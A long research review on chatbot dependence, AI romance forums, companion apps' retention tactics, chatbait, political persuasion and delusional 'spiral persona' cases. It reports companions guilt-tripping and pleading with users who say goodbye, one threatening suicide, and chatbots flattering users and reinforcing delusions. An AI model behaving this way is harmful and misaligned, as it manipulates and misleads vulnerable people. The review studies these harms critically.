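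One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika. Ninety percent reported loneliness, and 90 percent felt moderate or high social support from the chatbot. These answers are consistent with attachment or addiction but don't demonstrate either, since a lonely student who feels supported by Replika may easily put it away when friends visit. Impram and colleagues also object to grouping robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models together, because they offer very different kinds of contact. They see a wide range of involvement and no single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

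The review offers a strong argument against loose language but much weaker evidence that chatbot addiction doesn't exist. It covers only 12 studies, some of them about robots, and its search ended in 2025, before most of the Reddit studies described here came out. The team had also lost the records of its original search and had to reconstruct the set of studies, which it doesn't claim is complete.

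Future studies will need better measures of dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found that researchers either adapt scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or the internet, or write their own. Some of the new scales may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. A student who can't write an essay without ChatGPT and a man who can't sleep until his AI companion has said goodnight could both score highly.

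Other researchers defend the contested terms. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) argues that heavy chatbot use fits a behavioural addiction framework and may interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis. It is a viewpoint article based on emerging clinical observations, so it offers a hypothesis more than a rebuttal. De Freitas, who led the Replika studies, thinks attachment theory suits AI companions well because they answer back, are always available and rarely reject anyone. But Harvard D3 reports that he doesn't regard every user as addicted or every attachment as harmful. He expects trouble when a companion responds inconsistently, which an outage can cause.

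Outage posts can't settle the disagreement over attachment and addiction, because distress at separation is a mark of attachment and distress at losing access is a component of addiction. The same post can therefore support either view. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (2026), another scoping review, describes research that interprets discomfort without AI as a sign of an emotional bond. An irritated customer who is neither attached nor addicted might write something similar.

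Evidence about control and harm is more useful. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (2026) reserves "dependence" for cases where a person's control is impaired or their life suffers, which is close to the definition used here. If the account is accurate, the teenager who gave up sleep, schoolwork and friends was probably dependent by that standard, whether or not psychiatrists ever recognise a chatbot disorder. Waiting for them to do so would leave such people without help.

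It would also help to know whether the problem is dependence on a particular companion or on chatbots in general. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, proposes testing whether people who can't adapt to changes in one AI relationship suffer lasting distress beyond what their general dependence on AI would predict. Strong attachment alone wouldn't count as a problem. The test would require following the same people over time, which none of the Reddit studies did.

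### Timing, prediction and cause

Posts about compulsive use and relapse were public by 2025 at the latest, but there is no known date for when the same problems appeared among ordinary users. AISI's population survey recorded how often people in Britain used AI for emotional purposes, but its published results don't cover attempts to stop. It is therefore unknown how much earlier the problems appeared among Character.AI users, if they appeared earlier at all.

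The evidence on prediction is no better. Agarwal and colleagues pooled years of posts and acknowledge that their categories don't capture change over time. Zhu and colleagues and Namvarpour and colleagues also report totals for a whole period. AISI tracked posting by the hour, but the largest changes followed the state of Character.AI's servers, so they can't be used to forecast dependence among users of other services.

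The case that roleplay apps and general chatbots share a cause of compulsive use is more promising. Shen's team attributes compulsive use to how easily a chatbot grants almost any request, and general chatbots do this too. One of the three patterns the team describes, an endless loop of questions and answers, can occur without a fictional character. If the team is right, people who would never open a roleplay app could still find a chatbot hard to stop using. However, the posts that support this come from people who already thought they had a problem.

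## Romantic relationships that begin in a general chatbot

Few of the people who post on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI think they have a problem. The forum is for people in relationships with AI, and most of them use ChatGPT, which OpenAI didn't design for romance. The forum grew from 1,000 members in April 2025 to more than 5,300 in July, according to the technology news site Information Age. By October it had about 28,000, according to The Justice's *Many people like Artificial Intelligence, some people love it* (2025). *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 75,000 members.

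Some of that growth reflects publicity. The forum grew fastest around August 2025, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, and one member discovered it through a hateful post on r/ChatGPT. That person already had an AI companion, so their joining did not reflect a new relationship.

### The most popular posts

For *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues collected the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. They couldn't collect every post because Reddit limits data access, so posts that few members noticed are largely absent. Software grouped posts with similar meanings, and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, described each group for the researchers to check. Pictures of couples made up 20 percent of posts, discussion of ChatGPT 18 percent, dating and romance 17 percent, model updates and loss 17 percent, introductions of a partner 16 percent,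 and mutual support 12 percent.

Some members wear wedding rings. One received a two-month anniversary picture in which the boyfriend had two left arms and the lettering read "HAPPHAY".

Claude also labelled each post for details such as the chatbot involved, how the relationship began, and any benefits or harms. When a second model repeated the labelling, its labels agreed only moderately with Claude's (about 0.5 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement), so the smaller percentages are rough.

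About 37 percent of posts mentioned a relationship with ChatGPT or another OpenAI system, compared with 2.6 percent for Character.AI and 1.6 percent for Replika. Replika and Character.AI users have their own forums, so these figures don't show that people prefer general chatbots for romance. The 72 percent of users the team describes as single include everyone who didn't mention a human partner.

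### How the relationships began

Only 16.7 percent of the posts, or about 250, explained how a relationship started. In 10.2 percent of all posts the writer had not been looking for a companion, and in 6.5 percent the writer had. Most of the unplanned relationships grew out of practical tasks (6.6 percent of all posts), and fewer began with entertainment or curiosity. Relationships that grew out of practical tasks were therefore about as common as those the writer had sought. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that AI companionship "rarely begins intentionally", but these figures don't support so strong a claim.

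Saying that a relationship was unplanned also sounds more respectable. Members introducing a partner often stress that they weren't looking for one, and some add that they have jobs, families and friends. One member opened a ChatGPT account "to see what all the fuss was about", started saying please and thank you, and eventually named the chatbot Edgar Bloom. That account may be accurate, but people who did go looking for an AI boyfriend have less reason to say so in public, where strangers already mock them.

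Evidence from outside the forum's top posts makes it more credible that users drift into these relationships. The 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed had started with job applications, work advice, creative writing or roleplay, and none had set out to find romance. Vera told Tait that her romance with Claude "just kind of happened".

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) describes a similar path among people who relied on chatbots for emotional support. Most had first used them for schoolwork, planning or questions, and often didn't notice the change as it happened. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found the reverse among about half of its Replika users, who brought practical tasks, such as writing, into a mainly emotional relationship.

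Some people may be more likely than others to drift into a romantic relationship with a chatbot. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people whose AI relationships had begun between the ages of 18 and 25. Many had turned to a companion because they lacked support from other people or were under pressure, while some wanted to explore a fantasy or had seen influencers recommend it. A person can have such a reason and still drift into the relationship without planning to. For example, a lonely student might open ChatGPT for help with an essay and stay because the conversation turns to their day, while a classmate with many friends might close the window.

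### Benefits and harms

A quarter of the posts described a clear overall benefit to the writer's life, and 3 percent described a clear overall harm. Members most often mentioned feeling less lonely (12.2 percent), having support at any hour (11.9 percent) and having a safe place to express emotions (9.9 percent). In 4.2 percent of posts, the writer said a companion had helped them through a crisis.

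One member with borderline personality disorder wrote that their mind went quiet when they talked to their companion, Solin, which left them more energy for human friends. They added that they could live without him. Another member had kept to a plan to drink less alcohol for a week and gave their companion much of the credit. If a detailed account is enough to show that a kind of harm exists, accounts like these should count equally as evidence of benefit.

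Fabes gives a reason to take the happy posts seriously. People putting on a show for critics would presumably leave out their doubts, but 26 percent of the posts that were mainly about the writer's own relationship mixed positive and negative feelings. Chen and Hiniker found the same mixture in interviews. Their participants reported better wellbeing, new social skills and higher standards for future partners, but also said that the relationship felt like a drug they couldn't quit and that it left them less interested in dating people.

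Emotional dependency was the most commonly mentioned harm on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, appearing in 9.5 percent of posts. Confusion about reality appeared in 4.6 percent, avoidance of human relationships in 4.3 percent and suicidal thoughts in 1.7 percent. One member had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to GPT-4o and "get my baby back". No harm was mentioned in 71 percent of posts, but this is weaker evidence that users were unharmed than if they had answered "none" when asked.

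Some posts are hard to classify as evidence of harm or benefit. One writer used an AI companion to avoid self-harm because opening up to people had previously ended in abandonment and a suicide attempt. Pataranutaporn and colleagues treat this as one of the most severe cases. The companion may have kept the writer from getting better help, or it may have been the only help they would accept.

Posts reporting benefits outnumber posts reporting harm eight to one, mostly because of the forum itself. Moderators keep it supportive, members vote posts up or down, and people who regret an AI relationship have little reason to stay. Only 1.9 percent of posts warned others about risks.

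### Company rules and other people's opinions

Lee and colleagues studied how people maintain these relationships. Between October and December 2025, they collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and surveyed 43 people with AI companions, in addition to the 13 interviews. Survey respondents ranked the AI company just behind themselves and their companion in influence on the relationship, and ahead of online communities and friends.

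The company's influence was most obvious when ChatGPT's safety restrictions made a companion refuse affection or turn cold. Participants learned to avoid the words that triggered this, and one wrote "glow" in place of "love". Others stated in a standing instruction that they knew the relationship was a simulation. Many kept long records of shared memories and the companion's personality, and repeated familiar phrases after an update to restore its old manner. A few people liked the changes, including one who wrote that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic" on GPT-5.

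When none of this worked, participants copied their records to another service, such as Claude, Grok or Gemini, or to a model on their own computer. One who moved to Grok found the companion much the same, "maybe a little less poetic". Restricting one product may therefore move a relationship elsewhere without ending it, and the first company would see from its records only that a customer had left.

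Friends and family had less influence, but participants still controlled what these people knew. One told their adult children that the AI was for business. Another, whose husband asked them to end the AI relationship, answered that loving the companion took nothing away from him. Other partners were content, including a wife who liked how happy the companion made her spouse.

As press attention brought trolls to the public forums, the people Lee and colleagues interviewed came to prefer private or invitation-only groups. This makes Reddit less reliable as an early warning, because the public forum could become quieter while the number of relationships grows.

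### From Replika to ChatGPT

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) is the longest record of AI romance on Reddit. The team searched 1.38 million posts, written between March 2017 and August 2025, using strict word patterns to find people describing their own romantic or sexual relationship with an AI. The final set contained 3,292 posts from 24 forums.

The first of these posts appeared on r/replika on 18 July 2017, the first on r/CharacterAI on 4 October 2022, and the first on the forum for Nomi, another companion app, in August 2023. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI was not among the 24 forums. The Justice dates its founding to August 2024, while Pataranutaporn and colleagues date it to December. Replika users were therefore writing about romance at least seven years before ChatGPT users had a large forum for it. But ChatGPT didn't exist for the first five of those years, and some of its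 users may have fallen in love before they had an obvious place to post about it.

Many of the posts read like customer complaints. Technical problems were the main theme of 31 percent, and company rules, such as filters on sexual content, of 26 percent. Unwanted behaviour by the chatbot accounted for 20 percent and effects on users' lives for 17 percent. Only 6 percent were mainly about a happy relationship. Fabes studied eight communities that covered more than romance, and also found more posts about technical matters (32 percent) than about relationships (22 percent).

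Chang and colleagues gave each post a single theme, and every post came from someone who had described a relationship, so these figures don't mean that the writers cared more about software than about their partners. One post in the technical category came from a user who had lost access to their account, missed their Replika of two years, and felt awful that she might think they had abandoned her. Still, a busy month on a companion forum may only mean that a company released a bad update.

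Each year, the odds that a post was mainly about company rules rose by 36 percent, and the odds that it was mainly about a happy relationship fell by 30 percent. People may have become warier as companies tightened their rules. But r/replika supplied all the posts in 2017, and r/CharacterAI supplied a third of the whole collection despite starting only in 2022. The calculation included the year but not the forum, so some of the shift may come from different people using different products. Fabes pooled posts of any age, so it can't be used to separate these explanations.

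### What drift implies for ordinary users

If people fall in love with a chatbot they opened for work, the same could happen to anyone who opens one for work. That makes r/MyBoyfriendIsAI more relevant to ordinary users than a forum for an app that people install to find a partner. But the forum provides little evidence of how likely ordinary users are to fall in love with a chatbot.

Suppose a million people open a chatbot for help with work and a thousand open it looking for love. If one in 5,000 of the first group and one in ten of the second end up in a relationship with it, 200 people will have done so unintentionally and 100 intentionally. If all 300 joined a forum, two-thirds of its members could truthfully say they never meant it to happen. Most of these relationships can therefore be accidental even when the risk to each practical user is tiny, because practical use is so common.

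r/MyBoyfriendIsAI also leaves out people who drifted into a relationship and never posted, and people who left. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had ended their AI relationship, four of them within three months, whereas every relationship that was still going had lasted at least three months. A forum full of established couples will contain few people like those four. Lee and colleagues required survey respondents to have had a relationship of at least two months, which excluded the briefest ones.

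It isn't clear how including people who left the forum would change the picture. Those who got bored after six weeks would make AI romance look less gripping than the forum suggests, while those who left because the relationship was ruining their marriage would make it look more harmful.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) took a better approach by surveying the same 331 chatbot users twice. The number who described some form of companionship rose from 173 to 217. The share who described the chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner hardly changed, from 3.3 to 3.6 percent, or about a dozen people each time. The study left out anyone who had given up chatbots by the second survey, and a steady total could hide some people starting relationships while others ended them. Even so, these users moved towards companionship far more often than towards romance.

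The timing makes a stronger case for AI romance as an early indicator than for compulsive use. Replika users described AI romance publicly in 2017, well before a survey cited by Chang and colleagues found that up to 19 percent of American adults had used AI for romantic or sexual purposes. The ChatGPT forum is weaker evidence that AI romance has spread to ordinary users, because its members are as self-selected as the people who mourned GPT-4o.

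There is no sign yet that the forum predicts what happens among ordinary users. Its membership grew at least 75-fold within a year, but nobody has shown a matching rise in romance among ordinary users. There is better evidence that the same cause operates in both groups, because a general chatbot offers practical help and intimacy in the same conversation, and people can move from one to the other without deciding to. But ordinary users differ widely in how much support they already have, and the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed often had too little.

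## How companion chatbots persuade users to stay

People who get little support elsewhere may find it hard to leave an AI companion, and some companions make it harder by pleading with them to stay.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes this pressure using the accounts of 16 young adults who had dated a chatbot. Chen and Hiniker recruited participants on Reddit, Discord and RedNote, and also wrote to people who had posted publicly about their experiences. Thirteen participants shared excerpts they chose from their chat histories. Chen and Hiniker appear to have interviewed the same group for *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

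The tactics build on one another, though not always in the same order. A companion may start by claiming to have needs. One participant told his ChatGPT partner that he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He asked why it was worried, and the conversation moved from his tiredness to the chatbot's stated worry.

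The companion may also present the bond as unique. When one woman's parents didn't support her going to a concert, her companion promised to stay by her side even if others didn't understand her. When a Replika user said she feared dying alone, her companion replied that she would meet plenty of people, "and you have me". She said this made the companion seem more like a person than a tool. The same companion later encouraged her to go out and talk to people, so support and pressure can be hard to separate.

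Affection can then become conditional. One woman's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The arguments used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more. This is the study's clearest link between a companion's behaviour and a company's income.

Finally, companions may resist a goodbye. Some only asked to hear about the user's day later, but one Character.AI boyfriend threatened to kill himself when a user wanted to break up. She left, but the threat made her afraid to try another AI relationship.

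Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to retain users, but the chats don't show why the companions wrote what they did. A jealous reply might come from the company's instructions, the person who wrote the character, or a user's request for a dramatic romance.

### Replies to a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often companion apps pressure people who try to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. It made small talk for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which ones were manipulative. Because the team counted every reply, manipulative or not, it could calculate the proportion that were manipulative, which isn't possible from forum posts.

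PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59 percent of goodbyes, Talkie to 57 percent, Replika to 31 percent, Character.AI to 26.5 percent and Chai to 13.5 percent. The average was 37.4 percent for these five apps and 31 percent with Flourish, a wellness app that gave none. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so the differences between apps may partly reflect the characters.

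To test whether such replies work, the team asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Further messages per person | Further time |
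|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | None | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Curiosity ("I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13.4% | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Pressure to answer ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 19.8% | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34.2% | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Guilt ("I exist solely for you, remember?") | 21.1% | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

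The paper's main finding is that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the baseline was close to zero. Even the curiosity reply kept people for less than a minute and a half longer than the neutral one. Much of the extra conversation consisted of people trying to leave. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of users repeated that they were going, and 43 percent were polite. One user, whose companion had described grabbing them by the arm, suggested talking again "after 8:00 pm EST".

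The curiosity reply was the most effective tactic but one of the less common ones on the apps. If companies had carefully tuned their chatbots' replies to keep people talking, it should have been more common. The study does not establish how the behaviour arises or whether designers know how often it happens.

A second experiment tested the curiosity reply on 1,160 people chosen to represent the American population. The reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't require a long relationship. People who received it were more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing the conversation any more than the others did.

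Some tactics may also make users more likely to leave than others. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after guilt, 74 after restraint and 43 after the curiosity reply. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people aren't very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. That seems slightly too strong, because participants rated the curiosity reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, even though they were no more likely to say they would leave.

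Most American state bills on chatbot safety wouldn't address this kind of persuasion because, as Karpas notes, they mainly require companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't human. A user who knows that can still want to find out what the chatbot's "one more thing" is.

### Conversations that users donated or posted

The goodbye experiments lasted minutes, but some people talk to a companion for months. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed users' chat histories from Replika and Character.AI. Of the 303 adult users in an earlier survey, 167 agreed to donate conversations. The team excluded people who sent only screenshots and transcripts that were purely roleplay, which left 114 conversations from 110 people.

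The team's taxonomy of relational risks separates how a person relies on a companion from what happens to them as a result. Signs of emotional overreliance include trouble disengaging, leaving important judgments to the AI and putting it ahead of other people. Harm can affect the user's state of mind, a particular relationship or their wider social life. Counts of addiction signs in forum posts often mix overreliance with harm.

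At least one behaviour related to overreliance appeared in 63.2 percent of the conversations, but in only 9.8 percent of users' messages. Harm was visible in 10.5 percent of conversations (about 12). The first figure is high partly because a conversation counts if it contains even one such message, and long conversations offer more chances. The donors were also volunteers, but they contributed ordinary exchanges as well as dramatic ones. The overreliance categories describe the user's behaviour, so they can't show that the companion persuaded anyone to stay.

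A companion may also keep someone talking without asking them to stay, by responding warmly to whatever they feel. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) studied screenshots of chatbot conversations that users had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. From 39,554 conversations, they kept the 17,822 in which the user expressed a strong emotion. The companions tended to match the user's emotion from one message to the next, but overall they expressed more love and optimism, and less anger and disgust, than the users did.

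The chatbots also played along with 60 to 70 percent of users' sexual and violent messages, although the model that classified these replies agreed with human judges only 61 percent of the time. Chu and colleagues call the pattern "emotional sycophancy" and suggest that it could deepen dependence, but they didn't measure whether it did. People post screenshots because something funny, shocking or touching happened, and the team discarded the calmer ones, so the collection can't show how often such exchanges occur.

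### Political persuasion in the general population

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults on whether chatbots can change political opinions. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, rather than from a companion forum. They weren't a random sample of the public, but attachment to a chatbot wasn't their reason for joining.

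Each person rated their agreement with a political statement twice, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between ratings, most people talked to one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, for nine minutes on average, while a control group had no such conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues.

The chatbots moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. That is a lasting change of opinion on one issue, which is much narrower than a change in deeper beliefs.

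The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. The companions, by contrast, relied on guilt, curiosity and apparent affection.

Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. On average, 16 percent of the chatbots' factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 29.7 percent in the most persuasive combinations. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was told to focus on information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But instructing a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive, so the errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

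*Science* published these results before *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI could beat skilled human persuaders. But Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long political argument with a chatbot outside a paid study. A chatbot that was good at keeping people talking might partly overcome that obstacle, although neither their experiments nor those on goodbyes tested this skill together with political persuasion.

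A forum would have added little to the controlled experiments that measured political persuasion directly. Companion apps were more useful for discovering how chatbots pressure users to stay. De Freitas and colleagues first observed such replies on the apps, then tested them on people who hadn't chosen a companion.

### Teasers and comfort from general assistants

General assistants now use some similar tactics. Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* (2025) summarises an experiment by Lila Shroff, a journalist at The Atlantic, in which ChatGPT kept offering headache remedies, each supposedly quicker than the last. By March 2026, Reddit users were sharing more examples of this "chatbait". MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* quotes one in which an answer about a haircut ended by hinting at "one very specific mistake" that stylists make.

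OpenAI released an update that month to reduce such endings. Particle.news reported that some people said the teasers had made them stop using ChatGPT. A single teaser didn't make people want to leave in the goodbye experiments, but one after every answer might.

The teasers may come more from how a company sets up its product than from the underlying model. *Engagement bait is probably a system prompt phenomenon* describes a small test of Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude models without system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot. None of the models produced engagement bait. The test used a standard set of one-off requests, so it might have missed behaviour that appears only in longer conversations.

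*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages based on real ChatGPT conversations. The team checked the replies against rules against flattery, posing as a substitute for human company, prolonging conversations and similar behaviour. Grok-4.7 broke the rules in 13.8 percent of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6 percent. These rates don't reflect everyday use, because the team chose messages that had led older models to break the rules.

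Across all the models, 63 percent of the checks on replacing human relationships found a violation. The rule is strict, however, and a chatbot can break it by presenting itself as a source of comfort to someone in distress. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested replies to people who had mentioned suicidal thoughts and refused outside help. Most of the chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82.5 percent of their replies. Ending the conversation could have been worse, so offering to stay can be the right response and should not always be counted as manipulation.

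Pressure to stay probably appeared in companion apps first. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants remembered a farewell from Replika, several years earlier, that made her doubt whether to delete the app. But the dated evidence puts companion apps ahead by much less. De Freitas and colleagues released their paper in August 2025, and Shroff's account of ChatGPT followed in September. Shroff and the Reddit users who complained aren't a representative sample, so it isn't clear when ordinary users first noticed the teasers.

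There is no evidence yet that a rise in pressure on users of companion apps predicts a rise elsewhere. Among the general models that Huang and colleagues tested, the lowest violation rate fell by about half between April and September 2026, but no one has repeated the goodbye audit to provide a comparison. A single product update can also change the rate for hundreds of millions of people within days.

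The evidence for a shared cause is stronger, at least for curiosity. Appeals to curiosity kept ordinary adults talking after a five-minute chat, and ChatGPT's teasers worked in much the same way. The evidence that appeals to guilt and jealousy have spread to general chatbots is weaker, because the clearest examples come from people who were already treating the chatbots as partners.

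## Changes in users' beliefs and values during long conversations

In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began to write on Reddit that their chatbot had "awakened" and become conscious. These users took up new beliefs, and some spent months promoting them, whereas people in the goodbye experiments had stayed in a conversation a minute or so longer than they meant to.

### The awakened personas of 2025

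The main early account of these communities is Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Lopez wanted to learn what happened to people with AI-related psychosis and searched by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other sites. Lopez usually found users posting on behalf of chatbot characters, and only occasionally found psychosis. The characters claimed to be sentient and wrote constantly about spirals, recursion and consciousness. Lopez calls them "Spiral Personas".

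The post describes a typical case month by month. In April, someone with a new interest in ChatGPT reports that it has awakened, sometimes after they pasted in a "seed", a prompt that other users shared to awaken it. In May, they introduce the persona on forums about AI sentience, usually with a long manifesto that the chatbot wrote, and posts about their old interests gradually disappear from their account. User and persona call themselves a "dyad", and the relationship often becomes romantic. In June, they start a project, such as a website, a campaign for AI rights or a set of new seeds. By July, the chatbot writes almost all of the user's comments, and two users may paste messages back and forth so that their personas can talk to each other. In August, many users go back to posting about their earlier interests.

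Lopez found almost no cases like this before January 2025, then a few, then a sudden rise at the start of April. Lopez mainly suspects an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. The rise had already begun when ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats on 10 April, though users said this had helped their personas develop. The rise also began before a late-April release that many people criticised for its flattery.

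Lopez acknowledges that the timing and order of the stages varied between cases, and that the monthly sequence places the projects in June partly for narrative reasons. Lopez also calls the projects "very consistent" in the post. But in *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 follow-up for CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI, Lopez estimated that they appeared in about 30 percent of cases.

Few transcripts were available, so it's usually unclear what a user typed before the chatbot declared itself awake. Lopez thought the people most likely to be affected were heavy users of cannabis or psychedelics, people with a mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury, and people drawn to mysticism. But Lopez's post has no comparison group, and many people on forums about machine consciousness may fit that description without having a persona.

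In the comments under *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez reported recording 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands. By Lopez's figures, 190 million people used ChatGPT each day, so 10,000 cases would be about one in 19,000 daily users.

The chatbots wrote most of the posts, which makes it hard to tell what the users believed. One commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as an infectious kind of text without mentioning what Christians believe. Anyone who thinks a sentient being is in trouble has an ordinary reason to pass on its messages, and the commenter saw this as misguided altruism more than parasitism. Lopez replied that most of these users took the ideas at least somewhat seriously, and that the chatbots had also inflated their sense of importance. Another commenter asked for data behind the claim that most cases were harmful.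 That is a fair objection, since 115 cases collected by one person looking for a pattern can't establish what most cases are like.

One commenter described feeling "practically high" from April to late June 2025, eating little and believing that the AI was connected to their brain. They were also short of sleep because of work. They considered the experience a new mental state, but someone replied that it was textbook mania.

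A change counts as value drift only if it lasts, and many of these changes apparently didn't. CivAI reports that about half of the accounts Lopez tracked stopped posting about spirals after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. Some of these people may have kept their beliefs private, but others clearly gave them up. One apologised for all their earlier posts. Another had thought for six months that an AI might be conscious, until Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged the story. When they confronted ChatGPT, it replied that it had been trying to please them, though Lopez suspects that this answer was also an attempt to please. Value drift is more likely among the people who kept posting about spirals, but nobody has established how much their values changed.

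### How long conversations can lead to delusions

Transcripts can show what forum posts leave out. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Many participants came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, although the team couldn't identify the model used by nine participants. Nine of the logs contained new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. One user discussed discoveries in physics with the chatbot and then tried to found a church.

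The team had a language model label each message with up to 28 codes. It marked 15.5 percent of users' messages as showing delusional thinking. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they affirmed or flattered the user. In 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or their ideas, as when it told one person that theirs was the kind of insight that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

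The 70 percent figure includes messages that only summarised what the user had said, which chatbots do in harmless conversations too. Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparison group of untroubled users, so they can't say how unusual these chatbots were. The labelling model matched the researchers' majority judgement on 78 percent of sampled messages.

Constant agreement can help explain how a belief grows. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he may have found a flaw in quantum theory. A friend might change the subject or ask whether he has shown it to a physicist. The chatbot calls the idea original and offers to develop it, and in his next message he assumes the idea is good. After 50 such exchanges he has a theory, a name for it and a long document that seems to support it, but nobody has checked whether the flaw exists.

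Romance and claims of sentience can reinforce each other in a similar way. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbots in Moore and colleagues' logs were 7.4 times as likely to express it within their next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that they were sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after messages of romantic interest. Romance may not have prolonged them, because people who are already absorbed in a conversation are more likely to declare love. Lopez found that romantic roleplay with AI didn't seem to predict who would develop a Spiral Persona, but the two findings are compatible if the romance usually starts after the persona appears.

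Roleplay can turn into belief when the user and the chatbot stop treating it as a game. One of the 19 participants repeatedly engaged in sexual roleplay and asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into successive conversations, refining it each time. The chatbot then told the user that the message had produced "emergent behavior", but its evidence for an enduring personality was a description that the user kept supplying. Built-in memory can have the same effect without any pasting, since it may carry assumptions from one conversation into the next.

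### Persona drift

The chatbot's character can also change during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this persona drift inside three open models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3). They instructed each model to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a prophet, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from the average for the model's normal behaviour. This gave a direction, the "Assistant Axis", and a reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual helpful character.

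The team then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of topic. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it when the simulated user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about AI consciousness.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written, so length alone doesn't seem to cause the drift. The user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Models may therefore drift in long conversations because the user's messages become more emotional or mystical, partly in response to the chatbot's. In one test, a series of practical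 questions brought a model back to its usual character.

One simulated user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen hedged at first, but moved away from its normal character as the user insisted. When the user mentioned worried relatives, it answered, "You're not losing touch with reality." Lu and colleagues reran the conversation with the same user messages but kept the model's activations from falling below a fixed level on the axis. This time, Qwen responded more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. The same restriction cut harmful replies to another set of prompts by nearly 60 percent and did not reduce the model's ability on the team's tests.

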